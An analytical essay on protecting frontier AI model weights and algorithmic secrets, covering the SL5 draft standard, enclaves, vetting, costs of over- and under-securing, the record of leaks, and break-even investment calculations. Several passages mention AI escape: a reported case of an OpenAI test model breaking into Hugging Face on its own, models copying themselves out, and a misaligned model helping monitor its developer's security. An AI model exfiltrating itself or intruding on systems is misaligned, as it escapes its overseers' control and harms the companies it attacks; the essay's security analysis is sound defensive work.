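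The chips take even more planning. The draft calls for AI chips that decrypt a model only inside the chip and stop the host computer from reading their memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips meet this only partly, because they rely on the host's processor to help isolate the memory. Manufacturers can add such features only before they finalize a chip's design, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to negotiate with them early in the design process. If a developer waits until it knows what a particular run will produce, it will have to choose from the chips already on sale.

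The draft sets five levels of sensitivity for staff. Everyone fills in a detailed questionnaire about their background, and the company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough on their own. RAND explains that a government security clearance requires a sponsoring agency, and Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the industry. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law that gives job candidates the right to request a copy of their background reports. An expert on economic espionage told the US Senate that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A presidential memorandum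 of June 2026 lists help with vetting among the assistance the government may offer AI companies.

Thiergart and colleagues give no lead times in months for individual controls. The building figures below come from Bryan Construction's *Secure Facilities and SCIFs* and CSCI's *Secure Facilities as a Service (SFaaS)*, and both companies sell this kind of work. The figures are for defence and classified workspaces, so a large AI data center may well take longer. The last row shows the goal in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

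| Control | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| New building | Permits, design and construction | 18 to 24 months |
| Secure rooms from a specialist supplier | Design, construction and accreditation | 6 to 8 months, which the supplier calls roughly half the usual time |
| Chips with the required protections | Chip design and manufacture | Years |
| Vetted staff | Interviews, legal work and possibly government help | No figure in the standard |
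| Activating SL5 after all this preparation | Moving people, models and work into the new system | 3 to 6 months, as a goal |

Some of this work can happen in parallel, so the total time is less than the sum of the rows. But one late item can hold up the rest, since vetted staff and suitable chips are of little use without a secure site. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5. Thiergart's team is working with frontier developers to build prototypes of SL5 data centers, according to MATS, a research training program.

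### Secrets that last longer than a run

A developer also has to protect its algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These accumulate from one run to the next. In a July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal them and set out five levels of protection, each matched to one of RAND's classes of attackers. Most of these methods of theft also apply to weights. The six added for algorithmic insights include looking over someone's shoulder, getting an employee to reveal a secret in conversation, and learning it from a former employee.

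Someone who steals a training method, rather than a single model, can use it in every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who learned the technique before its publication could have made all its later language models more useful. If efficiency doubles every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated, two years of secret improvements would let a thief reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute.

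A developer that secures only its dangerous runs may fail to protect the methods behind them, because a run that produces a harmless model may use the method that makes the next model dangerous. By the time the developer isolates the second run, the method may already be in old code, meeting notes and chat messages. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

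Some insights lose their value quickly, since a rival may find the same thing within weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also relied on the judgement of twenty experts, who disagreed about the strongest measures. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential. A company may reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights. So because these secrets last a long time, a company has good reason to keep permanent security throughout the organization, but not to protect everything at the highest level.

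### Regulating companies or models

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide whether a law should apply to models or to the companies that make them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the companies. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced AI.

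AI developers have been compared to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, usually can't become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. In an AI company, a fault in one model or process can spread to others. For example, a model that works against its developer's intentions might help to train new models or monitor the company's security. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model has it. A law aimed at companies also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one.

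Setting requirements for a whole organization suits weight security well, because theft often depends on staff and systems shared across models. But a developer can't tell from its spending whether it needs SL3 or SL4, so it still has to forecast what its models will be able to do.

One reason to prefer rules about training runs, according to Caputo, is that regulators can estimate roughly what a large run will produce and prepare for that advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies notify the US government of frontier training runs and that runs that break the rules be stopped. Auditors could look for hidden runs in data centers' usage reports. A law based only on a company's size would not give regulators the same warning about a particular run.

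Rules about models can also cover dangerous models at smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if such models spread far beyond the leading developers, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. They are less worried that large companies would avoid the law by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, since courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law.

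The cost of one run can make a developer look smaller than it is. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of V3, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid, in which training one sufficiently large model brings the whole company under the law. A developer can set its own security requirements in a similar way, by choosing the level needed for the most dangerous model it expects to have and applying that level to everything that could give a thief access to the model.

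### Separating one run from the rest

A developer doesn't have to give every laptop and old model the same protection. The SL5 draft puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that contain only the models and the few programs that need direct access to them. The enclaves sit inside a larger network, also cut off from the outside world, where staff and AI systems can run experiments. Less risky models can run outside the enclaves.

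This arrangement leaves much less software to inspect. It also allows a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabit per second, copying it out would take 93 days. At about four bytes per token, the same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens a second, enough for many people to use the model at once. But copying out a model with 100 billion parameters would take just over nine days, so the limit has to be set for the smallest model that needs the protection.

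Separation can also shorten the lead time for vetting. Just Security recommends light checks for most employees, closer checks for those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests, and the strictest checks for the few who can move weights or switch off safeguards. Suppose a company can do the strictest vetting for 20 people a month, and 60 of its 3,000 employees need direct access to the weights. Vetting those 60 takes three months, compared with twelve and a half years for the whole staff.

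The saving would be smaller under the SL5 draft, because the larger network is also in Red Zones. Anyone who enters a Red Zone without an escort needs the highest level of vetting. If 600 researchers work there, vetting them at the same rate takes thirty months.

Anthropic learned the value of finer access controls in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told it to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. The dispute was about export rules rather than theft, but a company that can't distinguish between users has the same difficulty restricting access for security.

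To isolate a run completely, a developer has to duplicate the things its runs would otherwise share. A separate cluster doesn't help much against someone who can control it through the company's ordinary login system. At the highest level of protection for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for separate supply chains and for staff who each work in only one of the most sensitive compartments. They also list on-site living quarters. Thiergart thinks extreme compartmentalization would reduce the industry's productivity too much.

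Researchers also have to bring new code into an enclave, and each program is a possible way in for an attacker. The SL5 draft therefore requires all code to be tested and digitally signed, and bans interactive programming inside the enclave. A researcher whose experiment fails can't just edit the program and try again.

The results of protected work also have to leave the protected environment. If staff train a less protected model on a protected model's answers, the less protected model gains some of the other's abilities. People carry ideas from one project to another, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access may reveal one team's restricted work to another. Separating the weights better does little to prevent these transfers.

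Very large runs may not fit the enclave design. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and enclaves can't connect to one another over a network. For any transfer above the data limit, staff have to carry the data on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A developer that wants to keep enclaves as an option has to consider this when it chooses where to build its data centers, long before it plans a particular run.

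Separation also brings back the forecasting problem, because the developer has to decide before each run which area it belongs in. IFP proposes small government pilot sites that could take in models whose importance became clear only after training, but the sites would not protect those models' weights during pretraining. A developer can safely keep a run outside the strongest protection if the model will clearly be weaker than ones anyone can download and the run doesn't use valuable secret methods. Few of a frontier company's largest runs will meet both conditions.

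## What does it cost to secure a model too much, or too little?

Securing a model too much mostly burdens its developer, but if a model is secured too little and stolen, much of the harm falls on other people. Few figures exist for the harm from either error, and most of them are expert judgements.

### The price of strong security

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, the best public figure for SL5. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's report on model weights, doubts that anyone will build such a center without the US government's support. The estimate doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the data center, which a developer would need anyway. If security added a tenth to the cost of a $30 billion site, unneeded security would waste $3 billion. No developer has published what SL3 or SL4 costs.

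The largest companies could afford a $20 billion secure site. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash in October 2026 and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The site would take about 15% of that cash and equal about 2.5% of the computing commitments. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's cash would not have enough to pay for it.

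Lost sales could cost more than the buildings. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at all under SL5. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If SL5 forced Anthropic to withdraw models that bring in half of that, it would lose more than $20 billion in revenue in about seven months. The loss might be smaller by the time SL5 is needed, because Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, and they expect such a company's models to earn more through its own research than through customers.

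### Slower research

No developer has published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 slows research, but the SL5 draft includes requirements that would slow it. Besides banning interactive programming near the weights, the draft requires two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on them. Outside data must wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for hidden attacks and staff review anything flagged.

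How much an enclave slows a team depends on how often the team works with the weights. If work takes three times as long inside the enclave as it does now, a team that spends a tenth of its time on such work needs 20% longer to finish the same projects, and a team that spends four fifths of its time on it needs 160% longer.

Many safety researchers need direct access to a model's weights. The draft lists interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, among the activities that require it. Safety testers also use versions of a model that will not refuse dangerous requests, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should protect these internal versions more strongly than their public models. Strict security could therefore delay the work of finding out whether a model is safe more than the work of making it more capable.

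Restricting access would also keep many researchers from seeing their colleagues' results. In the April 2025 *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumed that about 1,000 people at a leading American developer handled model weights in their daily research. Dean expected some 2,000 to have access to its most important recent secrets by 2026, and a tightening in 2027 to cut that to 200 and then to about 100. At Dean's peak estimate, 1% of those with access are spies or under pressure from a foreign state, so going from 2,000 people to 200 would reduce the expected number of compromised staff from 20 to two. The other 1,800 would have to work without their company's newest findings. These numbers come from a fictional scenario, but they give an idea of how drastic the restrictions might be.

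Staff may also lose access to the newest model. Anthropic's employees reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and a strict access rule would take that benefit away from anyone it excluded. The SL5 draft lets models run experiments outside the enclaves without a full human review of the code, to preserve some of that benefit.

When security slows researchers, the company's progress slows by a smaller percentage, partly because progress also comes from more chips. In a simple model of AI research that Cotra used, research speed grows with the square root of labour. If security makes researchers 20% less productive, algorithms improve about 11% more slowly. If algorithms and extra compute each contribute half of the progress, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, total progress slows by about 5%, or 19 days a year. With a 50% loss of productivity, the company would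 lose 53 days. These estimates leave out time when chips sit idle while people wait for approval, which could be the larger loss.

### Staff and rivals

Some researchers may leave rather than work under such rules. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* describes laboratory employees who threaten to join a competitor when their employer adds friction they don't understand. This is one person's account, with no resignation figures to support it. Thiergart also expects location to be a problem, since few frontier engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. A very high proportion of the technical staff are not US citizens, so a citizens-only rule like those common in government work would exclude people the companies can't replace.

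A company that tightens security alone may lose ground to others that don't. Anthropic made a similar argument about safeguards in general when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company said that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. This argument is convenient for a company that would like to spend less on safeguards, but Nevo, who wants far more security than companies now have, also thinks that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage unless the other leading companies follow.

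How far it would fall behind is unclear. Nineteen days a year is short compared with the roughly eight months by which open-weight models trailed OpenAI's o3, but two leading companies may be only weeks apart.

An expensive requirement can also make a developer reluctant to conclude that it applies. Anthropic said that its old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. If a rule requires SL5 for a model that needs SL4, the developer may look for reasons why the rule doesn't apply, and the model may end up with SL3.

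### What a theft could cost

People already misuse models without stealing them. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 describes a hacking group that used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and attributed it with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state, but points out that the attribution is the company's own. Anthropic could detect the operation because the model ran on its own service, and it could not have monitored a stolen copy in the same way.

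Ordinary cybercrime gives a rough idea of what one successful attack costs. Surnow's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Disruption, legal fees and repairs add to the cost, and the reported figures for these are probably too low. Still, a $20 billion data center costs as much as about a thousand ransoms of the largest size. If thieves could use a stolen model only to extort companies, SL5 would be hard to justify. The case for it rests on much worse and less predictable harms, such as a biological weapon or a hostile state with automated AI researchers, and nobody has reliably estimated what those would cost.

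The developer also loses its commercial advantage. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that outsiders have tried to copy or extract its models, partly by sending them large numbers of systematic queries. If they succeed, competitors could sell similar products more cheaply and without Anthropic's safety controls. A rival that stole the weights would have the model itself and wouldn't need those queries. It would still lack the training data and know-how for the next model, so a single theft would let it match the developer for one generation at most, unless the stolen model could do much of the research for the next one.

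A government stands to lose its country's lead. In Dean's scenario, the leading American developer is about six months ahead of China until Chinese spies copy its best model in early 2027, which removes most of the lead at once. The developer's shareholders would not bear all of that loss, and Nevo gives this as one reason companies left to themselves invest too little in security. Nevo's example is Google DeepMind's 2025 plan to give only SL2 protection to models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop a criminal syndicate or an insider.

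### The record of thefts

No theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND's count of one or two leaks doesn't necessarily contradict this, since people who were allowed to access those files appear to have passed them on. The table lists the leaks with other publicly reported security failures at leading AI companies.

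| When | What happened | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA | Weights |
| 2023 | A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system | Private information about its technology |
| Early 2024 | Someone leaked a model from Mistral | Weights |
| Known by May 2025 | An engineer walked out of Google with company files | More than 500 documents on chip design |
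| Known by early 2026 | Intruders entered Microsoft's email systems | Access to emails |
| March 2026 | Anthropic misconfigured its publishing system | Early news of Mythos Preview |
| March 2026 | Anthropic exposed source code by mistake | The code of its Claude Code tool |
| April 2026 | An unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access | Use of Mythos Preview, with no reported copying of weights |

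Several of these failures began with insiders, partners or mistakes. None of those would have required a 1,000-person state operation, and fairly cheap measures might have prevented some of them. But the public record is biased toward careless leaks, which soon become news. If a skilled state group copied a file and left no trace, the theft would not appear in the table.

The absence of known outright thefts is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five developers each had weights worth stealing for three years, which makes fifteen company-years without a known theft. If every theft became public, this record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 18% per company. If half of all thefts stayed secret, it would rule out only a risk above about 36%. Even if every theft became public, a 5% yearly risk would produce no known thefts almost half the time.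 The past record is also a poor guide to current risk because the models of 2026 are far more valuable to a spy than those of 2023.

Dean reports a strong consensus among security professionals, polled anonymously at AI security workshops, that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most, though they also know more about how companies get hacked. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies' security in 2026 is broadly at SL3, which isn't designed to stop even a state's routine operations.

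AI systems may now be attackers. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was testing broke, on its own, into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. If a developer under-secures a model, the model could copy itself out, or thieves could steal it.

### What a developer can recover

A developer can't make stolen model weights useless the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company changes a stolen password. The weights work as well on the thief's chips as on the developer's, and improving security after the theft protects only later models.

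The harm can also grow with time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers models that can improve themselves or other AI systems. Such a model could be fairly harmless when it escapes or a thief copies it, and extremely dangerous months or years later. The paper calls this path speculative, but if it is possible, the developer could not judge the harm from a theft by what the model could do when it was stolen.

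Excess security delays work a little every week, and managers can see the delay. If they find after six months that a model needs less protection, they can drop the extra approvals and restore access within days. At the 5% slowdown in the earlier example, they will have lost about nine days of progress.

Money spent on buildings is harder to get back. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on secure construction and $300 million a year on guards, vetting and monitoring. If it relaxes its security after a year, it saves $300 million a year from then on, but not the $2 billion. A frontier company's usual mistake, however, would be building too early rather than building something it never needs. If a later model requires the site two years after it opens, and the company could have earned 8% a year on the money, it loses about $330 million on construction, plus the running costs in between.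 The loss is larger if the design goes out of date, which is quite possible with a standard still at version 0.1.

A company also spends money building the protection before it loses research time by using it. Nevo argues that developing the tools and sites for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to work under the restrictions until a model requires them. A company that builds too much can waste a great deal of money without delaying its research, as long as it has not yet imposed the restrictions.

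Thiergart warns that once AI automates the critical parts of AI research, progress could become so fast that a developer set back by days, weeks or months might never catch up. Thiergart is concerned about sabotage by a foreign state, but a company's own security rules could cause an equally long delay. If the company lost its lead this way, securing the model too much would be as irreversible for it as theft. Whether it would be as harmful to everyone else depends on who took the lead and how careful they were.

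### How much a stolen model loses with age

The theft of a model does less harm as other people get equally good models. In June 2026 Anthropic said that many other AI companies might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That would be 8 to 14 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic predicted this while expanding a program that gives defenders early access to the model, so it had some reason to stress the urgency. But the range is consistent with the eight months it took a free model to match o3.

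Suppose an equivalent model becomes available ten months after the original. A thief who takes the original's weights on the first day gets a ten-month head start, and one who takes them after eight months gets two. If the theft is equally likely at any time in those ten months, the average head start is five months. A developer therefore gains most from protecting a model when it is new, including the weeks before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

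A theft may add little to the total harm if it happens only months before equivalent models become free to download, because the thieves could soon have downloaded one anyway. Clymer and colleagues add that wider access to strong models can have benefits, such as better defences against misuse and less concentration of power. A secret theft by one state brings few of these benefits, since that state has no reason to share the model.

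This argument about ageing is weaker if a stolen model can help improve itself. In the earlier example, the thief kept a stolen model ahead of open-weight models for fifteen months by training it further. If the thief could improve it as fast as open-weight models advance, it would never lose its lead. Until now, a thief would have needed a talented research team to keep pace. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model able to do AI research would largely replace that team.

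The danger of sabotage also falls little as a model ages. Thiergart argues that a state that has caught up still has reason, perhaps more than before, to damage a rival's models or poison their training data. If old weights sit on the same network as a new training run, a developer may give attackers a way into the new run by relaxing security around the old weights because they have lost their value.

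### The hardware a thief needs

A thief also needs chips to run the model, and how many depends on the purpose. A trillion-parameter model that takes up a terabyte needs at least 13 H100 chips to run one copy, because each chip holds 80 gigabytes. In practice, that means two servers with eight chips each, which cost about $770 a day at $2 per chip-hour. A gang that collects ransoms in the millions could easily pay that, and so could a small group that wanted help with a weapon.

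Hardware is a serious obstacle only to large-scale use of the model. A cluster of 29,000 such chips could hold about 1,800 copies and would cost $1.4 million a day. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, so this would be a large automated workforce, but few organizations apart from states and big technology companies could assemble the chips without attracting notice. The need for hardware therefore reduces the harm from under-securing a model whose main danger is mass automation of research or hacking, but it reduces the harm much less for a model that could help a few people make a biological weapon.

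## How should unequal costs decide the level of protection?

If a theft would cost far more than unneeded security, a developer should sometimes buy stronger protection for a model that will probably turn out to be harmless. A short calculation shows when the extra protection is worth buying.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a run produces a dangerous model, and *L* the loss if someone steals that model. A higher security level costs an extra *C* and lowers the probability of theft by *r*. If the chance of theft over the model's useful life falls from 30% to 10%, for example, *r* is 0.2. The extra security prevents a loss only when the model is dangerous and a thief would otherwise have succeeded, so on average it saves *p* × *r* × *L*. The developer should buy it when

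*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

Meteorologists use a similar rule to decide how likely a storm must be before a precaution pays for itself.

In an invented case, *C* is $0.5 billion, *L* is $50 billion and *r* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.5/(0.2 × 50), or 5%. A run that the developer judges 90% likely to be harmless has a *p* of 10%, so it should still get the higher level, which would prevent $1 billion in losses on average at a cost of $0.5 billion. In most runs, though, the spending would prevent nothing. Over fifty such runs, the developer would spend $25 billion to prevent, on average, one $50 billion theft. Managers who judged each purchase by its result would soon stop approving them.

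The formula assigns no cost to the theft of a harmless model. If any theft also costs the developer $1 billion in lost business, the higher level of protection saves another $0.2 billion on average, whether or not the model is dangerous. That leaves $0.3 billion of the extra protection's cost to justify, so the threshold falls to 3%.

When there are several levels to choose from, the developer should compare each with the one below it. Suppose a still higher level costs another $5 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 2%. Even if the model is certain to be dangerous, that level saves only $4 billion on average, so it isn't worth buying. If *L* were $500 billion, it would be worth buying at any *p* above 12.5%.

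### Which input matters most

| Input | Value in the invented case | Range | Threshold for *p* across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost *C* | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion to $2 billion | 2.5% to 20% |
| Cut in theft probability *r* | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.05 | 2.5% to 20% |
| Loss *L* | $50 billion | $500 billion to $5 billion | 0.5% to 50% |

Doubling *C*, halving *r* and halving *L* each double the threshold. *L* matters most in practice because estimates of it vary most. A developer can estimate *C* by asking builders and suppliers for prices, and *r* can't be larger than the present chance of theft, but nothing comparable limits *L*.

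The developer has the most control over *r*. In the earlier example of a company with a 19% yearly risk of theft, rebuilding one model's servers cut the risk by 8 percentage points, while doing that and fixing the shared systems cut it by 17. If each plan costs $0.5 billion, the threshold is 12.5% for the first and about 6% for the second.

A run can also be dangerous in more than one way. The run described earlier had a 60% chance of helping amateur hackers and a 5% chance of automating AI research. Suppose that theft of the model would cause a loss of $2 billion if it could help amateur hackers and $500 billion if it could automate AI research. The expected losses are $1.2 billion from hacking and $25 billion from automated research, so a planner who considered only the more likely danger would miss almost all of the expected loss that security is meant to prevent.

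*L* may shrink over time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while companies spend a hundred times as much on running their models. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year, and would still have to pay to run it. If *L* fell to a quarter of its value, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. But OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, so training has not stalled in the way this argument requires.

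### Buying protection in stages

The simple rule assumes that the developer must buy protection now or never, but waiting may be better if the developer can learn more in the meantime. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a company that can hire security consultants for $1 million. The consultants are equally likely to prevent $40,000 or $200,000 of losses a month, and the company will know which after one month. Hiring them immediately for a year saves an average of $440,000 after their fee. Waiting a month and hiring them only if the higher figure is right saves an average of $600,000 after the fee, even though the fee stays the same. Waiting is worth more when the benefit is uncertain and the company can't get its money back.

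In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) reach a similar result for a company that faces 25 possible kinds of attack and doesn't know which is easiest. If it must choose all its defences at the start, it does best with 12. If it can add more after seeing what attackers do, it does best to start with 9. Starting with 9 raises the share of rounds in which it suffers attacks from 2.4% to 6.1%, but also raises its return on security spending from 31% to 53%.

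Many companies wait for a major breach before investing more in security. In case studies by Gordon and colleagues, which included Target and JPMorgan Chase, companies sharply increased their security spending after a major breach, and the long-term financial damage was usually small.

Both examples depend on losses that the company can survive and repair. In Böhme and Moore's model, a successful attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole asset the first time. The consultants could also start work as soon as the company hired them, while a secure building might take eighteen months to build.

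A developer can still gain from waiting if it starts the slow work first. In this invented example, $0.1 billion of the $0.5 billion cost pays for slow preparations, such as a shielded building, and $0.4 billion pays for finishing and running the system. The example assumes that a test during training will show without error whether the model is dangerous. Complete protection from the start cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If the developer prepares now and finishes only if the test shows that the model is dangerous, the cut is 15 points because the protection arrives a little late. If it does nothing until the test result, the cut is only 3 points because most of the danger has passed by the time the building is ready. The table gives the average saving after costs, in billions of dollars.

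| Chance that the model is dangerous | Buy everything now | Prepare now, finish if needed | Do nothing until the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.40 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3% | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 2.50 | 2.03 | 0.30 |

Preparing first is the best choice when *p* is between about 1.6% and 14%. For the run that is 90% likely to be harmless, preparing first is slightly better than buying everything, which is still far better than doing nothing until the test. A run with a 3% chance of being dangerous justifies the slow work but not the full price.

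The preparations give the developer the option, but not the obligation, to upgrade. Thiergart and colleagues describe their SL5 standard as a way of "preserving optionality". The option has value only if the developer would use it. If a developer builds the shell of a secure site and then refuses to move in after a bad test result, it has wasted the money it spent on the shell.

### What a checkpoint test is worth

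A test has value if its result can change what the developer buys. In the original now-or-never case, with *p* at 10%, buying the higher level saves an average of $0.5 billion after costs. With a perfect test before the decision, the developer would buy it only for dangerous models and save an average of $0.95 billion, so the test is worth the difference, $0.45 billion. The test would be worth slightly more if *p* were 5%, where the developer is least sure what to do, and only $0.05 billion if *p* were 90%.

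Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose one detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to 2.4%, which is below the threshold, so the developer can skip buying the protection. This test is worth about $0.22 billion. If it detected only half of dangerous models, the chance after a clean result would be 5.8%, which is above the threshold. The developer should then buy the protection whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

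Once the developer has paid for construction, a test can save only money that hasn't yet been spent. If $0.2 billion of the $0.5 billion is for guards, monitoring and other running costs, a perfect test after construction saves at most $0.18 billion on average, which is less than the imperfect test saves before construction. Because a long lead time means deciding before the training run, a developer may gain more from testing its existing models thoroughly than from a better test of the next model's checkpoints. Traditional models of investment under uncertainty leave out the choice to pay for a test, because they assume that information arrives only with time. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment* adapts these models to managers who can pay to reduce their uncertainty.

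### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists often start from a different model of security spending, in which a company can spend any amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company with one set of information to protect. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds without extra spending, *S*(*z*) the probability after the company spends *z*, and *H* the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The company chooses *z* to maximize

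[*v* − *S*(*z*)] × *H* − *z*.

It should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk, and Gordon and Loeb study two families of formulas for this:

*S*(*z*) = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S*(*z*) = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

Here *α* and *β* describe how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount is provably less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra security, and it is often much less. With the first formula, *β* = 1, *α* = 0.00001, *H* = $400,000 and *v* = 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best amount is about $41,400, or 21% of it.

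In the invented case, the chance of theft at the lower level is 30%. At a *p* of 10%, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, so the $0.5 billion purchase is just below the 37% limit of $0.55 billion. At a *p* of 6%, the limit is only $0.33 billion, but the break-even rule still favours buying, because the purchase saves $0.6 billion, more than its price. The results differ because Gordon and Loeb assume that even a very small amount of spending brings some protection, whereas two thirds of a secure building may bring none. They acknowledge that fixed costs can raise the best share above 37%, or make it best to spend nothing. The limit also doesn't hold in general, since other plausible formulas justify spending half of the expected loss or more.

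Several of Gordon and Loeb's other assumptions don't fit model weights. They count only losses to the company, and they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They assume a company protects a single set of information, but a developer's login system protects many models at once. Their model also has only one period, so it treats construction as taking no time. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and to sudden drops in risk, and finds that an expected change in technology can be a reason to spend less now. For a developer, that might mean waiting for chips with better built-in protection.

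They also hold the chance of an attack fixed, though a more capable AI model attracts stronger thieves. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits. It finds that the spending recommended by the original economic model is often too low, and that a defender may sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss. The 37% limit is therefore a poor reason to reject a large budget for securing model weights.

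Gordon and Loeb's second formula also makes highly vulnerable information so expensive to protect that the company may do best to spend nothing extra on it. In one of their examples, extra spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Some people take a similar view of AI. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think that developers can't keep AI systems from the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage disagrees about weights in particular, because their files are huge and almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to them. Algorithmic ideas are much harder to protect, since one employee can pass them on in a sentence or two.

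### Losses that fall on other people

A developer that follows the rule for its own benefit counts only its own share of *L* and leaves out the costs that fall on outsiders, which economists call an externality. If it would bear 10% of the $50 billion, its threshold rises from 5% to 50%. For a run with a *p* of 20%, the higher level would save $2 billion on average in total, but only $0.2 billion of that would go to the developer, so it would decline to spend $0.5 billion on the higher level.

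The developer's share of the harm from a theft may well be small. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft can also harm the public and the developer's country, and Brundage points out that the company may suffer no consequences at all if the public never learns of the theft. The executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed considered externalities little or not at all when deciding on security spending.

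Counting only part of the losses from a breach can sharply reduce what a company spends on defence. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a company's best spending on defence is √(*λθ*) − 1 units for each unit of AI it deploys, where *λ* is the size of the loss from a breach and *θ* is the AI's capability. If *λθ* is 1 or less, the company spends nothing. Suppose *λθ* is 9 when *λ* includes everyone's losses, so the best spending is 2 units. A company that counts a quarter of those losses spends half a unit, and one that counts a ninth spends nothing.

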